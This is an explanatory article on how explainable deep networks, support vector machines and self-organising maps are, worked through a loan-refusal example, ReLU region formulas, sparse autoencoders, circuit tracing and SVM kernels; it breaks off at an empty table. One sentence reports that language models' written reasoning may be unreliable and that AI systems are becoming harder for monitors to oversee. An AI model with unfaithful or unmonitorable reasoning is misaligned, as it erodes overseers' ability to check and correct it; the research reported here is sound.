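# Explainability of deep networks and support vector machines compared with self-organising maps

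## What does it mean for a classifier to be explainable?

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to one of several classes. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications, hospitals to sort scans, and security teams to separate attacks from ordinary network traffic. People who receive these decisions or have to act on them often want to know why a case was assigned to one class rather than another. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to answer that question.

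Much of that research starts from the view that deep networks and support vector machines (SVMs), two powerful families of classifier, are black boxes. Anyone with access to such a model can inspect its stored numbers but cannot tell from them why it decided as it did. Self-organising maps (SOMs), which store typical cases on a two-dimensional grid, have a better reputation for explainability. *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems Using Competitive Learning Techniques* (Ables, Kirby and colleagues, 2023) calls them and their relatives "innately explainable". That claim is hard to assess because researchers use "explainable" for several properties, and a model can have some of them without the rest.

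### A loan applicant

Suppose a lender describes every applicant by three numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1: years in work, debt and savings. One applicant has 0.50 for years in work, 0.80 for debt and 0.30 for savings. These numbers are the applicant's features, and the decision, "refuse" or "grant", is the label, in the standard vocabulary given in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020). Training sets the model's internal numbers using the records of earlier applicants. The three features place each applicant at a point in a cube. The trained model divides the cube into a region of refusals and a region of grants, separated by a surface called the decision boundary.

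A linear model has the simplest boundary, a flat plane. With weights invented for the example, its rule might be:

score = 2 × years in work − 3 × debt + 2 × savings + 0.5

The lender refuses anyone who scores below zero. This applicant scores 1.0 − 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.3 and gets no loan.

The three families divide the cube differently. A deep network passes the features through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer, so its boundary can take very complicated shapes. An SVM separates two classes by the widest possible margin. It often uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are, which lets the boundary curve. A SOM holds a grid of nodes, each with a prototype, a stored vector that resembles an example. A new applicant gets the class of the node whose prototype is closest.

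### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers call their models interpretable without defining the term. He split transparency, the opposite of being a black box, into three properties.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every step from the input and stored numbers to the output in reasonable time. The linear loan model is simulatable because it needs only three multiplications and three additions or subtractions. A model is *decomposable* if each input, stored number and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The loan model is also decomposable. For example, its weight of −3 means that an extra 0.10 of debt lowers an applicant's score by 0.3 points. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution,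 even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

A model can easily have one of these properties and lack another. If the lender's linear model used 10,000 features instead of three, each weight would still have a meaning and the theory of its training would still hold, but at five seconds a step, the multiplications alone would take a person about fourteen hours. If the model used three features, but each was an anonymous index that an earlier program had computed from hundreds of bank records, anyone could do the arithmetic without being able to say what it meant. A neural network with three inputs, two intermediate units and one output has eleven stored numbers, so a person could work it by hand. However, its intermediate sums need not correspond to anything a lender would recognise, and there is no proof that its training reaches a unique solution.

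A model's interpretability depends on its size as much as its type. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguished a model's size from the work needed to reach one decision. For example, a balanced decision tree with 1,024 end points classifies any case with ten yes-or-no questions, though few people could take in the whole tree.

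Deep networks have one advantage over linear models, which is that they usually work on raw or lightly processed features. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to reach similar accuracy, and so lose decomposability. A linear model's weights are also harder to interpret than they look, because they depend on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The weight on savings in the loan model could shift in the same way if the lender added income.

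Later authors have kept the three names but changed the definitions. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat the properties as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The eleven-number network is a counterexample, at least on Lipton's definitions. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, applies algorithmic transparency to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open. A deep network with published weights would pass that test, which makes it a poor way to tell the three families apart. Lipton's definition depends on what people know about where training will end, which is harder to establish for a SOM than it may seem. Ables, Kirby and colleagues (2022), in *Creating an Explainable Intrusion Detection System Using Self Organizing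 Maps*, credit the SOM with "algorithmic decomposability and tractability" because its algorithm is short, but people can describe a short algorithm without knowing what it will produce.

### Kinds of explanation

An inherently interpretable model is one whose decisions can be explained by reading its own workings directly. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. LIME and SHAP, two popular examples, score the features behind a prediction. Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues (2021), in *The Coming of Age of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Models*, use "interpretable" for inherently interpretable models and "explainable" for models explained post hoc. They count SOMs as interpretable because a reader can look at the prototypes and the distance measure. Other authors use the two words as synonyms, and SOM advocates use "innately explainable" to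 mean what Lisboa and colleagues call interpretable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for using interpretable models rather than post-hoc explanations wherever the stakes are high.

Explanations also differ in form. An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to a decision. In the linear model, debt contributes −2.4, years in work +1.0 and savings +0.6. A counterfactual describes a changed case that the model would classify differently. With debt of 0.70 instead of 0.80, the applicant would score exactly zero and get the loan. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Debt has by far the largest attribution here, but debt of 0.80 is not a sufficient reason for refusal, since someone with the same debt and the highest possible values for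 work and savings would score 2.1 and get the loan. No pair of this applicant's values is sufficient either.

A local explanation accounts for one decision, while a global explanation accounts for the whole model. In a linear model of loan decisions, the two are nearly the same because debt has the same weight for every applicant. If the decision boundary is curved, debt may count heavily for applicants with little saved and hardly at all for those with a lot, so an explanation of one refusal may not apply to the next applicant. Lipton gives an extreme case from image classifiers, where changing a single pixel can greatly change the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influence the output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues more broadly that most available methods are, at best, reliable locally and misleading globally.

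For testing, the most important distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. If the lender's letter gave a missed payment as the reason, the applicant might well believe it, even though the model has no feature for missed payments. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, consider a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because it gives the judge no cause for suspicion.

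Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to models that supposedly need no added explanation. They argue that researchers must verify claims of inherent interpretability with the same tests they apply to post-hoc methods. Their precedent is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to words. Researchers had treated it as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning. The warning also applies to SOMs. In their 2022 paper, Ables and colleagues base the map's explainability on its two-dimensional display, which a user can take in by eye, but the decision depends on distances across all the features. Researchers therefore need to test whether a person who can read the display also understands the decision.

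### DARPA's definition and what it leaves unmeasured

SOM advocates take their standard of explainability from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which launched a programme on explainable AI in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives the agency's definition of explainable systems as those that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how they will behave in future. For the lender, this would mean an explanation of the refusal, some indication of which applicants the model tends to misjudge, and enough understanding of the model to predict its decision on the next applicant. Gunning and Aha class both SVMs and deep networks as opaque. Ables and colleagues (2023) wrote that competitive learning, the family of methods that includes the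 SOM, can meet all of DARPA's criteria.

By DARPA's measures, a model's design alone cannot make it explainable. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that an automatic measure would be convenient, but they insist on judging explanations by how much they help people. Their framework covers the quality of the explanation against preset criteria, the user's satisfaction, the user's mental model of the system, performance on the task, and whether the user trusts the system when it deserves trust.

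The framework has no separate test of faithfulness. The test of the mental model comes closest, since it includes asking users to predict the system's decisions in new situations, and a false explanation will often cause wrong predictions. But false explanations can also improve users' performance. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their performance would rise, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

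### The reader and the purpose

What counts as an explanation also depends on who wants it and why. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define a model as explainable to a given audience if the details or reasons it gives make its functioning clear to that audience. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list four purposes of explanation: to justify decisions, to control a model by finding its flaws, to improve it, and to discover new knowledge. An engineer looking for errors may want to see all the weights, while a rejected applicant probably wants to know what to change.

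The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on what such an applicant should be told. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Providing the algorithm is not enough. It may well be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in the data would have altered the result, which is close to giving a counterfactual. The ruling fits the claim in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that why-questions call for contrastive and selective answers. It also means that a model may be perfectly simulatable and still not explain the decision to the person it concerns.

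American rules require less in one respect. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, a lender must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it scored. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "debt" would be enough. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. That is sensible advice for readability, but it works poorly for large models. If 10,000 small contributions make up a score, the four largest may account for very little of it, and a complete list would be too long to read.

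Explainability also requires access to the model. Interpretability research usually assumes that somebody can inspect the model, and *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats access, openness, documentation and reproducibility as separate from the model's simplicity. A loan applicant learns nothing from a three-feature rule that the lender keeps secret. However, models from all three families can equally be kept secret, so secrecy gives no reason to prefer one family.

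### Criteria for comparing the three families

In 2021, Lisboa and colleagues found no complete consensus on how to evaluate explanations. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) write in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that the field still lacks general theories from which to design interpretable methods. But existing proposals overlap enough to yield six criteria that apply to deep networks, SVMs and SOMs.

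| Criterion | Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Can a person step through the model, say what each part means, and know what training will produce? | Inspection of the model at its real size; mathematics of training |
| Coverage | Does the model's own working give both local and global explanations, or must a separate method supply them? | Comparison of each explanation with the decision rule |
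| Faithfulness | Does the explanation match what the model computes? | Computer tests, such as removing the features an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes |
| Stability | Do similar applicants get similar explanations, and do they survive retraining? | Repeated runs and small changes to the input |
| Accuracy | How often is the model right about cases outside its training data? | Results on the same data under the same conditions |
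| Use to people | Can readers predict, correct or contest decisions better than without the explanation? | Experiments with people |

Accuracy belongs on the list because transparency does not make up for misjudging many applicants. Gunning and Aha saw an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, but their graph of it was a sketch, not a plot of measurements. Barbiero and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that the trade-off is an artefact of how people design models. Any trade-off across deep networks, support vector machines and self-organising maps has to be measured.

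## Why is a deep network called a black box when every weight can be seen?

A network small enough to work by hand shows why access to every weight seldom explains a decision, and what changes as networks grow.

### One applicant, layer by layer

Suppose the lender uses the eleven-number network, with three inputs, two hidden units and one output. Eight of the numbers are weights and three are constants called biases. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, set out the calculation. Each hidden unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds the results and its bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A very common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. The output unit then takes one more weighted sum. With invented weights, and hidden biases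 of zero, the network might be:

unit 1 = ReLU(2 × years in work − debt + savings)

unit 2 = ReLU(−years in work + 2 × debt − savings)

score = unit 1 − unit 2 + 0.1

For the applicant with 0.50 for years in work, 0.80 for debt and 0.30 for savings, unit 1's sum is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5 and unit 2's is −0.5 + 1.6 − 0.3 = 0.8. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither. The score is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.2, and the lender refuses. A deeper network repeats the same steps, using each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs.

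A reader might label unit 1 "financial strength" and unit 2 "financial strain". Those labels fit because the example has convenient weights, but training does not guarantee weights that are so easy to label.

### How training sets the weights

Training usually begins with random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. Suppose an earlier applicant had the same three values, got a loan and repaid it. The target score for that record could be +1, and −1 for someone who defaulted. The loss measures the network's error, for instance as the squared difference between score and target. For a score of −0.2, the loss is (−0.2 − 1)² = 1.44.

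The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each stored number. Take the weight of 2 between debt and unit 2. Raising it by 0.01 would raise the unit's value by 0.008, lower the score by the same amount and raise the loss by about 0.019. The exact rate is 1.92, and because it is positive, the weight should come down. The update is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

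With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls from 2 to about 1.98. The algorithm calculates the rates for all eleven numbers in one backward pass from output to input, then changes the numbers together. After this update, the applicant's score is −0.06 and the loss is 1.12. Training repeats the step over all the records, often many thousands of times.

The loss depends only on the score and the target, so a hidden unit affects the loss only through the score. The training procedure does not require the unit to represent anything a lender would recognise. For example, doubling all the weights into unit 1 and halving the weight out of it would change the unit's value from 0.5 to 1.0 but leave every possible applicant's score unchanged.

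Researchers have still found neurons in vision models that appear to represent meaningful visual concepts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares training to evolution, which has simple basic principles but produces complex organisms. Gradient descent cannot be the whole cause of the opacity, because it could also set the weights of the lender's linear rule, and that rule would still be readable.

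### Where the opacity comes from

Size is the most obvious reason deep networks are called black boxes. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues trace the label to the networks' hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, far more than anyone could step through. But size alone does not make the individual parts meaningless, as the linear model with 10,000 features showed.

Stacking non-linear steps makes the weights even harder to interpret. The effect of an early-layer weight on the output depends on the later weights and on which ReLU units let a value through. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, each feature reaches the output by 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, routes. Some routes may raise the score while others lower it, and different routes are active for different applicants.

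The units may also not correspond to single concepts. A layer of two units might carry two concepts, "pays late" and "moved house recently". If paying late raises both units equally, while a recent move raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, each unit responds to both concepts. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A reader can learn little from either unit alone, but someone who knew the arrangement could recover both concepts exactly by adding and subtracting the two values. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rotating the concepts relative to the units in this way is enough to make the units polysemantic.

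Recovering concepts is harder in a layer that carries more of them than it has units, which is called superposition. To store three concepts in two units, a network can give each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. A concept at strength 1 then also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two directions. A ReLU removes negative readings, so one concept at a time comes through cleanly, but when two occur together each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that seldom occur together. No arrangement avoids the interference entirely. Shi and colleagues give the general limit: for *d* directions of unit length in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps, counting each pair twice, add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. For three directions in a plane the limit is 1.5, which the 120-degree arrangement meets exactly. In a real network, researchers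 usually know neither the concepts nor their directions and have to estimate both.

Networks with very different weights can also be equally accurate. Some of the differences are harmless, since a layer of 100 units has about 10<sup>158</sup> possible orderings that all compute the same function. Others matter to the applicant. Suppose that everyone in the lender's records with debt above 0.70 also had savings below 0.40, and vice versa. A network that relied on debt and one that relied on savings could then be equally accurate on those records and refuse this applicant for different reasons. They would disagree about an applicant whose debt and savings were both high or both low, but the records contain no such person. Correlated features cause this problem in linear models too, but hidden layers add many more ways of reaching the same accuracy. Even a complete reading of one network would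 explain only that network's decision, and would not show that the records support its reason over the other network's.

### Exactly linear, one region at a time

ReLU networks have a surprisingly readable property. For any one applicant, each hidden unit is either on, passing its sum along, or off, contributing zero. Once a reader knows which units are on, the rest is addition and multiplication by constants, and the whole network collapses into a linear formula. All applicants with the same pattern of on and off units share that formula, and Sudjianto and colleagues show that they occupy a single region with flat sides. For a network with two hidden layers, the local weights are the matrix product

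**w** **D**₂ **W**₁ **D**₁ **W**₀

where **W**₀ and **W**₁ hold the weights into the hidden layers, **w** holds the output weights, and **D**₁ and **D**₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The formula is exact, which sets it apart from methods that fit an approximate explanation from outside.

The lender's two-unit network divides the cube of applicants into three regions.

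| Units switched on | Score inside the region |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 × years in work − 3 × debt + 2 × savings + 0.1 |
| Unit 1 only | 2 × years in work − debt + savings + 0.1 |
| Unit 2 only | years in work − 2 × debt + savings + 0.1 |

At least one unit is always on for values between 0 and 1. The refused applicant falls in the region where both are on, so debt has a weight of −3 and contributes −2.4 to the score. This is a faithful local explanation. It also gives a counterfactual, that the score would reach zero if debt fell to about 0.73.

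The formula can be wrong outside its region. If the same applicant cut debt to 0.10, the formula would predict a score of 1.9, but the true score is 1.3 because unit 2 switches off when debt falls to 0.40. A larger network has many more such switches. Sudjianto and colleagues work through a toy network with two inputs and six hidden units that already has 22 regions. The number of regions can grow as fast as *k*<sup>*dL*</sup> for *d* features and *L* hidden layers of *k* units each. With only three features and three layers of 100 units, this is 10<sup>18</sup>.

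Most of those regions would contain no applicants. Ten thousand past records can occupy at most ten thousand regions, so a lender could in principle list every formula in use, though the list could still run to ten thousand formulas. Sudjianto and colleagues also found that some regions in oversized networks contain a single case, or cases from only one class, which they call a critical issue. The formula in a single-case region correctly describes what the network does there, but it has not been tested on a second applicant. To address this, they merge neighbouring regions with similar formulas and attach the single-case regions to larger neighbours. This shortens the list but replaces the original network with a simplified one.

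Rewriting the regions as a decision tree does not remove the problem. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that these networks are equivalent to decision trees that test several features at once. A tree large enough to reproduce a deep network would fail Lipton's test of simulatability, as the network does, even though decision trees are generally considered interpretable.

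*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) is more selective, following only some of the units that are on, along connected paths from input to output. In the lender's network, the path through unit 1 adds 0.5 to the applicant's score and the path through unit 2 subtracts 0.8. A single list of weights would merge the contribution in the applicant's favour with the one against. The paths also show that debt lowers the score through both units, by 0.8 points through unit 1 and 1.6 through unit 2. Two paths are easy to read, but if there were a million, someone would have to choose which ones to show.

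### Opening networks from the inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer what a network's internal values represent and how the network combines them. Most of their recent work concerns language models, which are deep networks trained to predict text. These models can write out their reasoning, but that text may be unreliable. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitors commonly depend on this written reasoning, and tests before release indicate that AI systems are losing several of the properties that make monitoring possible.

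The main tool for finding concepts in superposition is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the values of one layer, a vector **x**, and rebuilds them as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the strengths *z* of the entries in use:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths), where **x̂** = *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + …

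Researchers then label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. But this loss has the same gap as the original network's loss, because no term in it requires an entry to match a concept the network uses.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed that good reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder's dictionary is right. The experiment used artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Some directions were common but most were rare, and about 20 were active at a time. Four leading autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Failure is not inevitable, since the best design found 99.9% of the directions in an easier version where all were equally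 frequent.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on two real language models while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The finding is stronger evidence against the usual scores than against the autoencoders. One of the restricted designs let each direction drift to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, which leaves room for a learned component of 0.6. Shi and colleagues also report that some tests of control over specific tasks do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones.

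A dictionary of concepts does not show how a network combines them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a method for tracing this one prompt at a time. Language models alternate blocks of ordinary hidden units with attention layers, which move information between words. The method replaces the hidden units with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to imitate them. It fixes the attention patterns at their values for that prompt and adds error terms for everything the transcoder gets wrong. The direct effects of dictionary entries on one another then become linear, much as a ReLU network does once its on and off units are known. The result is a graph in which each arrow has a numerical contribution, like those of debt and savings in the loan example.

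Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" entries activating "Texas" entries, which combined with "capital" entries to promote "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas entries in the real model and activated those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step inference. In about half of the rhyming poems they studied, the model activated candidate rhyme words for the end of a line before it began writing that line.

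These interventions are strong evidence because they change the model, not just the description of it. They do not show how much of the model the description covers, which researchers have measured in several ways.

| Work | Model | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic report of 2024, as cited by Shi and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Variation in a middle layer that sparse autoencoders reproduce | At least 65% |
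| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer test model | Prompts on which the replacement model, without error terms, predicts the same next word or word fragment | 50% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer test model | Influence from input to output that avoids the error terms | 61% |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts that gave satisfying insight, in the authors' judgement | About 25% |

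Shi and colleagues warn against treating such figures as estimates of the same unexplained share, because each is a fraction of something different. The 50% figure also comes from a deliberately demanding set of prompts, since Ameisen and colleagues left out those on which the model was most confident. The 25% figure may be the most informative for someone who wants an explanation, but it overstates the method's success, because Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

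The graphs leave out some of the model's computation because attention is frozen. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the answer "B" in the graph came mainly from an entry for text that follows "(b)". The graph did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step happened in attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added attention patterns to the graphs. Errors also build up with depth. When the researchers disturbed an entry, the replacement and the real model responded similarly one layer later, but the discrepancies grew substantially over the following layers.

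The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so researchers make it readable by pruning it, by default to about a tenth of its nodes, and then grouping what remains by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the approach to a model that also reads images, likewise relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. The explanation is therefore partly the work of the person who selects what to include. Researchers also disagree about the best units to trace. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed raw neurons, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits are already sparse among the neurons themselves, which would make a separate dictionary less necessary.

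These graphs are all local explanations. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to get a global explanation by reading the replacement model's weights directly. They succeeded for the addition of small numbers, but they generally found the weights harder to interpret than the graphs because of interference between entries.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, uses a different tool to find the concepts that a model is disposed to put into words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this readable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer, but it had a large influence on the model's output. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then replaced part of its internal representation with the matching part for another item. The new item entered the model's top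 five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the readable part, and in 5% when they swapped the rest. A small share of a layer's variation can therefore strongly affect a particular behaviour, which is one more reason not to read the coverage figures as shares of the computation. The researchers describe the tool as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary.

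These methods may transfer poorly to classifiers for loans or network attacks. A researcher can label a dictionary entry in a language model by reading the sentences that activate it, but rows of numbers are much harder to interpret. For a small ReLU network on such data, the exact formulas for each region probably show the network's inner workings better, as long as the regions containing data are few enough for a person to review.

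## Why is a support vector machine called a black box?

An SVM can be as easy to read as the lender's linear rule or nearly as hard to read as a deep network, depending mainly on its kernel.

### A flat boundary with readable weights

A linear SVM has the same form as the lender's linear rule, with the weights collected in **w** and a constant *b*:

*f*(**x**) = **w** · **x** + *b*

If several flat boundaries would separate the two classes, training picks the one with the widest margin, the band around the boundary that the nearest cases on each side just touch. The edges of the band lie at *f* = 1 and *f* = −1, so its width is 2/‖**w**‖, where ‖**w**‖ is the length of the weight vector. Real classes usually overlap, so training lets some cases fall inside the band or on the wrong side of it, at a cost. It minimises

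½‖**w**‖² + *C* × (sum of the shortfalls)

where a case's shortfall is the distance, in points of score, to its own edge of the band. The developer chooses *C*, which sets how much the shortfalls count against a wide margin.

Bellotti and Crook (2009), in *Support Vector Machines for Credit Scoring and discovery of significant features*, applied SVMs to about 25,000 credit card customers with 34 features each. They labelled defaulters +1, so a positive weight means higher risk, and put all the features on the same scale so that the weights could be compared. In the linear SVM, owning a home had a typical weight of −0.280 and a large outstanding balance had a typical weight of +0.325. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gave the same directions and largely the same ranking of important features.

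With the same labels, the lender's linear rule changes sign:

score = −2 × years in work + 3 × debt − 2 × savings − 0.5

The applicant with 0.50 for years in work, 0.80 for debt and 0.30 for savings now scores +0.3, which again means refusal. If an SVM had learned this rule, its margin would be about 0.49 wide and the applicant would be only 0.07 from the boundary. The weight of 3 on debt would mean the same as before.

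### How the kernel replaces features with cases

Training an SVM produces a number *α* for every past case. The support vectors are the cases for which *α* is above zero. With *y* = +1 for a defaulter and −1 for someone who repaid, the trained model is

*f*(**x**) = *α*₁*y*₁*K*(**x**₁, **x**) + *α*₂*y*₂*K*(**x**₂, **x**) + … + *b*

where *K* is the kernel and the sum runs over the support vectors. In a linear SVM, *K* multiplies the two cases feature by feature and adds the products. The sum can then be rearranged by feature, and even thousands of support vectors collapse into one weight each for years in work, debt and savings.

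Some curved boundaries also allow this. The polynomial kernel (**x**ᵢ · **x** + 1)² expands into a constant and nine terms for the lender's three features: each feature, each square and each product of two different features. Vinge and McKelvey, in *Understanding Support Vector Machines with Polynomial Kernels*, show that such models are built from terms related to the statistical moments of the support vectors. The weight on debt × savings, for example, depends on how those two features vary together among the support vectors. With 34 features, the list of weights would be long but still finite, at 629.

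The popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends on the distance *d* between two cases:

*K* = exp(−*γd*²) = 1 − *γd*² + *γ*²*d*⁴/2 − *γ*³*d*⁶/6 + …

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−*γd*²), equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance *d* between them grows, faster if *γ* is large. It can be expanded into an infinite sum of terms in *d*², *d*⁴, *d*⁶ and so on. Since *d*² adds up the squared differences in years in work, debt and savings, the term in *d*² treats the features separately. The term in *d*⁴ multiplies them in pairs, and the term in *d*⁶ multiplies all three. No finite list of feature weights reproduces this sum, so the only exact finite description left is the list of support vectors, which are past cases.

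### One applicant and four support vectors

Suppose the lender's RBF model has four support vectors, with *γ* = 2 and *b* = 0. These numbers are invented.

| Support vector | Squared distance from the applicant | *α* | *K* | Contribution to *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer defaulter | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.819 | +0.819 |
| Farther defaulter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.368 | +0.184 |
| Nearer repayer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.549 | −0.494 |
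| Farther repayer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.165 | −0.099 |

The contributions add up to 0.410, so the lender refuses the loan. The table is a completely faithful account of the calculation. It shows that the refusal depends on the nearer defaulter's term, without which the score would be −0.409 and the applicant would get the loan.

But the table doesn't show whether debt, savings or years in work made the applicant resemble that defaulter. The defaulter might have had 0.20 for years in work, 0.90 for debt and 0.30 for savings. Values of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40 would give the same squared distance of 0.1, and so the same contribution. If the applicant cut debt from 0.80 to 0.70, the contribution would fall to 0.771 in the first case but rise to 0.905 in the second, because there the cut would bring the applicant's debt closer to the defaulter's. Telling the applicant only about the resemblance wouldn't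 show them what to change, and it wouldn't meet the American rule that a refusal must describe the factors the lender scored.

Someone with the support vectors' full records can use calculus to find the exact rate at which the score changes with debt for a given applicant. However, that rate changes as soon as the applicant's data change. The corresponding formula for a ReLU network stays exact throughout a region of inputs, so a small ReLU network can offer a local explanation that holds over a wider range of inputs than an RBF SVM's.

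Real models also have far more than four support vectors. Bellotti and Crook's best tuned RBF model had 7,803. With 34 features, comparing a customer with one support vector takes about 100 steps of arithmetic, so at five seconds a step a person would need about 45 days without a break to score one customer. The RBF model's extra complexity did not improve its results on these data. It and the linear model both had an average AUC of 0.783 on test cases, meaning that each ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter about 78% of the time.

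### Why support vectors are seldom typical

The list is harder to use because training selects support vectors that are nearly the opposite of typical customers. A case outside the margin and on the correct side of the boundary gets an *α* of zero and drops out of the model. Cases on the edge of the margin can have any value from zero to *C*, while those inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary get the maximum, *C*.

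*Visualization of Support Vector Machines with Unsupervised Learning* (Hamel, 2006) illustrates this with a small example in which one class forms a tight cluster around (0, 0, 0) and the other a loose cluster around (5, 5, 5). The cases at exactly those two points get an *α* of zero, and the six cases nearer the boundary become the support vectors.

In Bellotti and Crook's data, the classes overlap so much that about two thirds of the training cases became support vectors, and the model misclassified many of them. A lender could therefore refuse an applicant partly for resembling a defaulter whom the same model classifies as creditworthy, which would be a strange precedent to cite for the refusal.

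An SVM is opaque for different reasons than a deep network. An RBF model is hard to read because it has many support vectors and its kernel mixes the features. SVM training, however, is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution, and the same data, kernel and settings produce essentially the same boundary every time. An SVM therefore has algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense. It also has no hidden units whose meaning a researcher must guess.

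Although training an SVM is a convex problem, the kernel and settings still have to be chosen, and very different choices can be equally accurate. Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, trained RBF models to separate two concentric circles. Models with *γ* = 2 and *γ* = 1/128 both classified every training and test case correctly, but their method could explain only the second. The choice among equally accurate SVMs therefore depends on the settings, rather than on random starting weights as in a deep network.

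### Charts of one and two features

Van Belle and colleagues expand the kernel and keep only the terms that involve one or two features. Colour bars show the effect of each feature, and coloured squares show the effect of each pair. A reader adds up the points for a case to get its score, as with a nomogram, the printed chart that doctors use to calculate risks. The chart is exact for linear kernels and polynomial kernels of degree two. For other kernels, its usefulness depends on how much the omitted terms matter. The researchers checked this by comparing the chart's classifications with the SVM's.

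| Data | Kernel | SVM accuracy on test cases | Agreement between chart and SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
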